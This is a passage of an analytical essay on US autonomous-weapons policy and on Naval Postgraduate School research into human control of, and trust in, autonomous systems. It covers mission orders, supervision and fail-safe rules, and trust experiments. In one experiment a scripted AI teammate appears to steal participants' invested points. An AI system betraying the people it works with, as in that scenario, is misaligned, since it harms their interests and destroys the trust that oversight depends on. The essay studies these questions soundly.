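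Much of this disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If the whole half-hour mission is a single attack, the commander controlled it by setting its limits. If every strike is a separate attack, nobody decided to attack the second or third radar. Deveraux quotes a US paper for the 2018 UN talks that compares an autonomous system confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same ground. The comparison is reasonable if the whole complex is a military objective, but it doesn't help with a town where a few buildings are lawful targets and the rest are homes.

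### Control through mission orders

It is hard to find public NPS theses since 2012 whose main question is the directive, human control or the command of human-machine teams. Students may have covered these subjects in restricted theses or in chapters of theses on other topics. The difficulty of finding such theses does not show whether officers at the school regard the directive as a barrier, a safeguard or too vague.

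The school's ethical control project published a report on the problem in 2020. It had an industry sponsor and is not a student thesis. In its approach, people supervise an unmanned system through mission orders that contain ethical constraints as well as tasks. Both people and computers can read the orders, so software can check them for contradictions before anyone tries the mission in simulation. The report concludes that people can keep control of distant systems, even with poor communications, if the orders are well defined and the messages secure. A sponsor that might build such systems has an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right.

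Suppose a ship sends an armed drone boat to follow a suspicious vessel. The boat has orders to stay out of a marked fishing area, fire only with an officer's permission, and return after an hour without contact. If an enemy jams the communications link, these constraints still work because they are stored on board. The boat can't get permission to fire, so it doesn't, and the suspicious vessel may escape.

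The navy could instead let the boat fire without permission at any vessel that matches a description. Jamming would no longer protect the enemy, but the boat would be an autonomous weapon. It would also be acting on old information, because the officer couldn't change its orders if a crew surrendered or a hospital ship arrived during the blackout.

Mission orders can therefore preserve an earlier human decision but can't supply a new one. This could well satisfy the directive if conditions are unlikely to change much before the mission ends, but it is a weaker answer for people who want control over each attack. This limit matters in practice because electronic warfare in Ukraine has disrupted remotely piloted systems, as War on the Rocks notes, and militaries want weapons that keep working without a communications link.

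The directive requires a system to "terminate the engagement" if it can't stay within its limits or get more input. Deveraux reads this as requiring a system that can't finish its mission within those limits and can't reach an operator to destroy itself or return to base. Deveraux thinks this is too restrictive because it burdens units with poor communications. However, the directive doesn't mention self-destruction or a return to base, and a drone that loses its link but remains within its time and area may continue.

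### Deveraux's case for clearer rules

Deveraux's main complaint is that the directive explains how to get a weapon approved but gives a commander little help in deciding when to use it. The word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times, and the instruction to use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law could apply to any weapon. The complaint is largely right, though the directive also tells the services and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to develop doctrine, tactics and training, and some of the missing detail may belong there.

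The monograph proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators and planners would need training and a formal qualification. The level of command that could authorize a launch would depend on the weapon and the theater, so a division might control a drone that flies deep into enemy territory while a battalion controls a less controversial one. Staffs would fill in a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Investigators would report unintended engagements to a shared database, much as the military does with aviation accidents.

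For the radar drone, the checklist would improve on the word "appropriate". An officer would have to write down that the search may last 30 minutes, and an investigator could later ask why it lasted 50. The checklist wouldn't show whether 30 minutes was reasonable, and it would be only as reliable as the intelligence it was based on.

Deveraux goes further, wanting policy to affirm that a legal planning process by a trained and certified staff satisfies the standard of appropriate judgment. The monograph supports this with a similar principle from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who thinks a weapon's use meets the standard if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Neither version is quite enough, because a qualified staff can follow every step and still make a bad decision. Work's principle also sets no limit on how long the weapon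 may search after the decision. The UN expert group's 2023 report, which Deveraux cites, addresses that gap better by calling for limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

The weakest part of the monograph is its claim that people are "always in control" of autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when to use them. Deveraux even wants to define the loop so that no weapon could be outside human control. Under that definition, a drone that strayed from its mission and bombed a school would still be under human control, so the term couldn't distinguish a safe mission from a reckless one. Deveraux's point about responsibility is stronger and doesn't need this definition, since a commander can be responsible for launching a weapon precisely because nobody will be able to control it later.

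### The policy in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. It then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons.

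On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The update was due September 3, but no revised version seems to have appeared in public. The 2023 text is probably still in force, though the department may have issued a new one without much publicity.

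The argument over the update is partly about definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating the existing ones. CSIS wants the whole kill chain defined as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose software combines drone and satellite data, picks a target and sends the coordinates to an artillery battery. The gun fires only at the coordinates it receives, so assessing the gun alone would miss the software's part in choosing the target. A broader definition would cover that software, but it might also cover ordinary planning software unless the department specified which functions matter.

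In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the department would collect data on failures and near misses, much as Deveraux recommends. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

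These safeguards come from a committee that largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The supervision rule could be a problem for the radar drone, because an operator can't intervene when the link is jammed. Lawmakers would have to specify whether a system must allow supervision at all times or only when communications work. The text also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association points out.

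The committee's text had not become law by late July. Senate Democrats blocked the bill that month over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026), but that version still needed Senate approval. There is no clear sign that the Senate framework has been enacted since.

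The same Senate draft called for a robotics and autonomous systems command to handle training, doctrine and operations. The Pentagon is now planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the fall. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines for setting it up. Such a command could give officers the practical guidance that Deveraux finds missing, if its job includes writing that guidance.

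## Trust in autonomous systems and how the theses measured it

An operator who can override a machine has to decide when to do so, and that decision depends partly on how much the operator trusts the machine. Several NPS students have written theses on this trust. The systems they studied scout, search, share points in a game or give advice, and none fires at anyone.

*Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements* (Johnson, 2016) defines trust as a person's attitude toward relying on a system when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This attitude grows out of what the person knows, perceives and believes about the system. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behavior, such as letting the machine do the job. A Marine may distrust a robot but use it on a sergeant's orders, or trust it but leave it in the truck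 because it takes too long to unpack.

Trustworthiness is how well and how safely a system actually performs. Assurance is the evidence of trustworthiness from design, testing and review. A system may be trustworthy before anyone has tested it enough to know.

An invented example shows why more trust isn't always better. A robot checks rooms for hazards and is right 90 percent of the time in clear conditions but only 60 percent of the time in smoke. A Marine working alone is right 80 percent of the time in both conditions. They face 50 clear rooms and 50 smoky ones.

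| What the Marine does | Right in clear rooms | Right in smoky rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the robot | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Never uses the robot | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Uses the robot only in clear rooms | 45 | 40 | 85 |

The Marine who gets 85 right has calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot as much as its performance in each situation warrants. A Marine who uses it in smoke gets ten fewer answers right, and one who refuses to use it in clear rooms gets five fewer. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to the first mistake. An NPS thesis, *Observational Oversight for Understanding Trust in Interactive Human and AI Systems* (2019), names both automation bias and under-use as problems that a better understanding of trust could help people avoid.

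If a survey put this Marine's trust at five out of seven, we still wouldn't know which row of the table to expect. To measure calibration, a researcher has to vary how good the machine is and see whether people change how they use it to match. Also, every mistake counts the same in the totals. If one kind of mistake meant shooting a civilian and another meant searching an empty room twice, 85 right answers might not be the best result.

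### A teammate that steals

People can lose trust in a machine for reasons other than inaccuracy. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (Clark, 2018) compared how people respond when an automated teammate makes an error and when it seems to betray them. Researchers had mostly studied errors because they assumed automation couldn't betray anyone. Clark thought this assumption should be re-examined as AI advanced and hackers became more skilled, since a hacker could turn a well-designed machine against its user.

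Participants worked with an AI teammate called BRIAN. They earned points in visual searches and could then invest them in BRIAN, which chose how to share the profits. Participants lost all the points they had invested in both conditions, but the apparent reason was an error by BRIAN in one and theft by BRIAN in the other. Clark's conference slides, *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* (2018), list 106 participants. The slides date from two months before the thesis, so the final number could differ slightly.

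Clark measured both stated trust and behavior, including how often participants relied on BRIAN, how long they took to decide and how much they invested. Average stated trust was significantly lower after the theft than after the error. Investment matched stated trust more closely than reliance did, and Clark suggests that investment may be a better measure of trust.

That may depend on what the trust is for. Someone whose partner has just stolen from them has good reason to stop investing, but the partner can still be good at spotting shapes on a screen. Participants could reasonably stop giving BRIAN points and keep using its help with the searches. If some did, their reliance was a poor guide to their general attitude to BRIAN, but it was still the right thing to measure for finding out whether they would use it.

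The difference between the two conditions was also larger among participants who invested more. They had more to lose, which could explain a stronger reaction to theft. But participants chose their own investments, so the heavy investors may already have been more trusting.

The stakes in Clark's experiment were points, and it involved no lethal decisions. The closest military case is probably a scout robot that an enemy has hacked. Its reports might be accurate for weeks and then wrong at the moment the enemy chose, so it would be sensible to suddenly lose all trust in it, even if its average accuracy was high. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that most research on trust assumes that teammates share a goal, and warns that goals may diverge in fast-changing, adversarial settings.

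### The Camp Lejeune experiment

In *This Is My Robot* (2020), Major Daniel Yurkovich examined whether Marines would trust a robot more if they believed they had trained it themselves. In an earlier study by Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder, people chose search plans more often from a system that humans had helped to train than from one that trained without them, but said they trusted the first system's plans less. Other people had done that training, so Yurkovich had each Marine judge a robot that he had apparently trained himself.

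The experiment took place at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, in February 2020, with 40 male infantry Marines ranked from lance corporal to sergeant. Yurkovich had planned for 50 but lost two days to bad weather and the Marines' own training. Mollie McGuire advised both Clark and Yurkovich.

The robot was a real ground vehicle, small enough for a person to carry, but its autonomy was fake. Each Marine first counted red blocks on a screen, as a stand-in for the other work a squad leader does in a fight. He then steered a virtual copy of the robot through hallways, rooms and a courtyard in a video game. The researchers told 19 of the Marines that the robot was learning from the way they played, and showed them a changing diagram of a neural network to make this believable. They told the other 21 that the game would teach them what the robot could do, and that its autonomous mode was "currently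 the best in the Silicon Valley industry".

Next, each Marine chose between remote control and autonomous mode. If he chose remote control, the researchers pretended that the controller wouldn't connect, so all 40 used the "autonomous" robot. It searched a courtyard and a building while the Marine counted blocks again and monitored its video, wearing glasses that tracked where he looked.

A hidden operator drove the robot. For the Marines who thought they had trained it, the operator copied some of their choices from the game, such as whether to stop and inspect a cardboard box. For the others, the operator drove the same way every time. Afterward, a researcher asked each Marine whether he was ready to send his men into the building, and he filled in a 12-question trust survey. The researchers then explained the deceptions and asked again for consent to use the data.

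| Measure | "Trained" the robot | Ready-made robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 | 0.167 |
| Average trust score (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.96 | 0.746 |
| Average glances at the robot's video | 37.2 | 36.6 | 0.817 |
| Average time in the game | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.029 |

A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the hypothesis, or at least this extreme, depending on the test. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, Yurkovich found no significant difference in choice of mode, stated trust, glances, glance length or block-counting speed.

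Training a robot may still affect trust. In the choice of mode, 63 percent of the Marines who trained their robot picked autonomy, compared with 43 percent of those given a ready-made one. With only 40 Marines, the data are roughly compatible with anything from a 10-point preference for the ready-made robot to a 50-point preference for the trained one. Also, only the group with the ready-made robot heard the praise for Silicon Valley. If that praise raised their trust, it could have hidden a benefit from training.

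The only significant result was that Marines who thought they were teaching the robot spent longer in the game. Yurkovich plausibly took this to mean that they treated the training as a real task. But neither of the two main hypotheses was about time spent, and the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.058.

The thesis also gives an effect size of about 3 for the extra time, but the correct figure is probably about 1 or less. An effect size of 3 would mean that the gap between the groups was three times the usual variation among Marines within a group. The calculation appears to use standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in an average, instead of standard deviations, which describe the variation among people.

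The choice of mode is the best evidence about reliance, because each Marine made it freely and thought it would count. The scores they later gave the robot are harder to interpret, because 19 of the 40 had asked for remote control and then had to use the robot in a mode they had rejected, after hearing that the last participant had dropped the controller. Yurkovich suspected that this might have lowered their trust. They gave the robot slightly lower scores than the Marines who had chosen autonomy, 4.69 against 5.04, but the gap wasn't significant, and they may have been warier of the robot from the start.

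Glances are also an ambiguous measure of trust. Yurkovich treated fewer looks at the robot's video as a sign of trust, but pointed out that Marines who thought they had trained the robot might watch it to see how their training had turned out. Four Marines looked at only one of the two screens for the entire search. A Marine who never looks at the robot's video may trust the robot completely, or may be absorbed in counting blocks.

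The experiment couldn't measure calibration, because Yurkovich didn't vary how well the robot performed. The robot only scouted, and a Marine who sent his men in too early faced no penalty. Yurkovich recommended adding a competition or a bad consequence next time, so that participants would feel they had something to lose.

The press drew firmer lessons from the work after *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) presented it at a military training conference. C4ISRNET's *Robots are coming to Marine units* (2021) reported the main takeaway as that Marines don't trust AI unless they understand it and train with it regularly. That may be true, but all 40 Marines trained in the game, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The U.S. Marines' official account, *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (2020), wrongly called the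 machine an autonomous robot.

### What operators need to know about the machine

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the military lacked models of what operators need to know about a system to keep trusting it. Lieutenant Bradley Johnson tried to work this out for a hypothetical drone, starting from its design.

The drone would do a job that a Navy helicopter already did. A helicopter from a lone warship can fly out of radio range, identify distant vessels and come back into range to report, and its crew can say if they are unsure. The remotely piloted drones of the time needed a continuous link to their operators. To work out of radio range, a drone would have to plan its own route, run its own sensors and decide what it was looking at.

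Johnson divided the mission into functions, such as searching an area and detecting, tracking and identifying vessels. Some functions involve reasoning, such as matching an image to a known type of ship, while others don't, such as reading a database or solving an equation. For each type of function, Johnson considered how its purpose, process and performance relate to what people know, perceive and believe about it. Johnson then turned the resulting "trust needs" into example design requirements.

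To take an example that isn't Johnson's, a helicopter crew might report that a vessel was probably a fishing boat but that the light was poor. If a drone sends only the words "fishing boat", the ship's captain won't know that the light was poor. An engineer could therefore require the drone to send the picture and an estimate of how reliable the match is. Planning for this is much easier before anyone has designed the software and the display, and Johnson's main conclusion is that engineers should do the analysis that early.

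Johnson had no participants, so the thesis measured neither stated trust nor reliance, and its requirements are best read as hypotheses. Yurkovich describes a study by Jianlong Zhou and Fang Chen that gives some support to the general idea. In that study, an indicator of an AI model's uncertainty and expected performance helped people calibrate their trust. Such an indicator has to be accurate, though. If a drone reported 90 percent confidence in haze but was right only 60 percent of the time in those conditions, it would encourage the captain to rely on it too much. Johnson also left the targeting and engagement steps of the kill chain out of the model, so the thesis doesn't address what someone would need to know before letting the drone attack.

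### Trust and adoption

Adesanya and Shivashankar, in *Trust and Understandability in Autonomous and Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (September 2019), studied why the military was slow to adopt unmanned boats. They took a 2016 model of trust by Gari Palmer, Anne Selwyn and Dan Zwillinger and added military factors, including regulations, the risk to troops, the time between wars and catastrophic failures. They modeled adoption with S-curves, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off once most potential users have the technology. The model also uses smoothing, which generally averages new information with old, so that one good or bad voyage changes the result only gradually.

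Kehinde Adesanya and Santhosh Shivashankar found a relationship between understandability and adoption, and concluded that the Navy would be more likely to adopt the boats if designers and buyers took trust into account. This result comes from their model, which estimates trust and adoption mathematically and doesn't measure what sailors say or do. If a modeler assumes that sailors trust what they understand and adopt what they trust, understandable boats will spread faster in the model. Testing the relationship would take adoption records for boats that differ in how easy they are to understand, or an experiment with crews. The thesis also doesn't study lethal decisions.

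A system's accuracy may also affect trust more than users' understanding of it does. Yurkovich describes an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which 327 people judged an AI system that looked for offensive tweets. Explanations that didn't reflect how the system worked reduced trust, but the system's accuracy had the largest effect. Low adoption doesn't always mean that people trust a system too little. A captain who refuses to take a boat that often loses its way in fog may have well-calibrated trust in it.

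Anderson and Mun (2019), in *Technology Trust*, also wanted the military to adopt autonomous systems faster. Michael Anderson was then a doctoral student at NPS and Johnathan Mun a research professor, so this is not a master's thesis. They began by informally interviewing a small group of veterans and serving personnel who had used equipment that could injure them if it failed. Several had been seriously injured that way. The group valued hands-on experience and a system's reputation within the team, and preferred simple equipment to new equipment with features they didn't need.

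Experience with a system is slow and sometimes dangerous to acquire, so Anderson and Mun proposed substituting a trust score based on the odds that something will go wrong. They planned to compare people who did and didn't see a score, at low, medium and high levels of control over the system. Their proposed outcomes included how useful people found the system and whether they intended to use it, which is not the same as relying on it. In the doctoral dissertation *Technology Trust*, Anderson (2021) went on to study how describing a system in humanlike terms affects people's acceptance of it.

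A single score would be risky for the room-checking robot in the invented example. The robot averages 75 percent over all 100 rooms, so a Marine who is right 80 percent of the time would sensibly leave it behind and get 80 rooms right instead of 85. Two scores, one for clear air and one for smoke, would solve the problem. A real robot might need dozens of scores, for rain, darkness, crowds and other conditions, and at some point there would be too many for anyone to read.

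Others at the school have looked at ways to change trust without changing the machine. Thompson (2021), in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, analyzed ways to influence how much military units trust AI, including the use of mental shortcuts. A 2024 thesis, *Impact of Language Manipulation on Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, is about the effect of wording. Such methods could help people who underrate a good system, but they could just as easily make people overrate a bad one, so anyone who uses them first needs to know how well the system performs.

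Asking about trust may change how people behave. Yurkovich considered surveying Marines before and after the robot's search but worried that the first survey would bias them. Linus Torner later wrote an NPS thesis on this kind of problem, *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance* (2023).

### Assurance for machines that keep learning

Adesanya and Shivashankar observed that components of autonomous systems generally go through rigorous testing, but designers and testers don't usually consider whether people will trust the result. Later, in 2023, the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop methods for assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work for the center at the Army's Armaments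 Center in New Jersey.

Some of Yurkovich's recommendations would make assurance harder. He imagines giving each Marine a robot with a removable "brain" that already has basic infantry skills. The Marine would train the brain further in a video game, plug it into a robot for exercises or operations, and go over its performance with it afterward. The robot would make only nonlethal decisions on its own, such as how fast to move and where to position itself.

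If 500 Marines did this, there would soon be 500 slightly different robots. A test of one would be weaker evidence about the others, and a test from March might not apply in June. For a scout, that could be worth accepting so that the Marine knows the robot's habits well. It would be much harder to accept in a weapon, since Directive 3000.09 calls for new testing when a system changes. The developers could test the extremes of a few settings, such as speed and search pattern, and let Marines adjust only those.

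Marines would also need to see the test results. A finding that a robot is right only 60 percent of the time in smoke would be evidence about its trustworthiness, but a Marine who never heard about it might still use the robot in smoke, especially after many good results in clear air.
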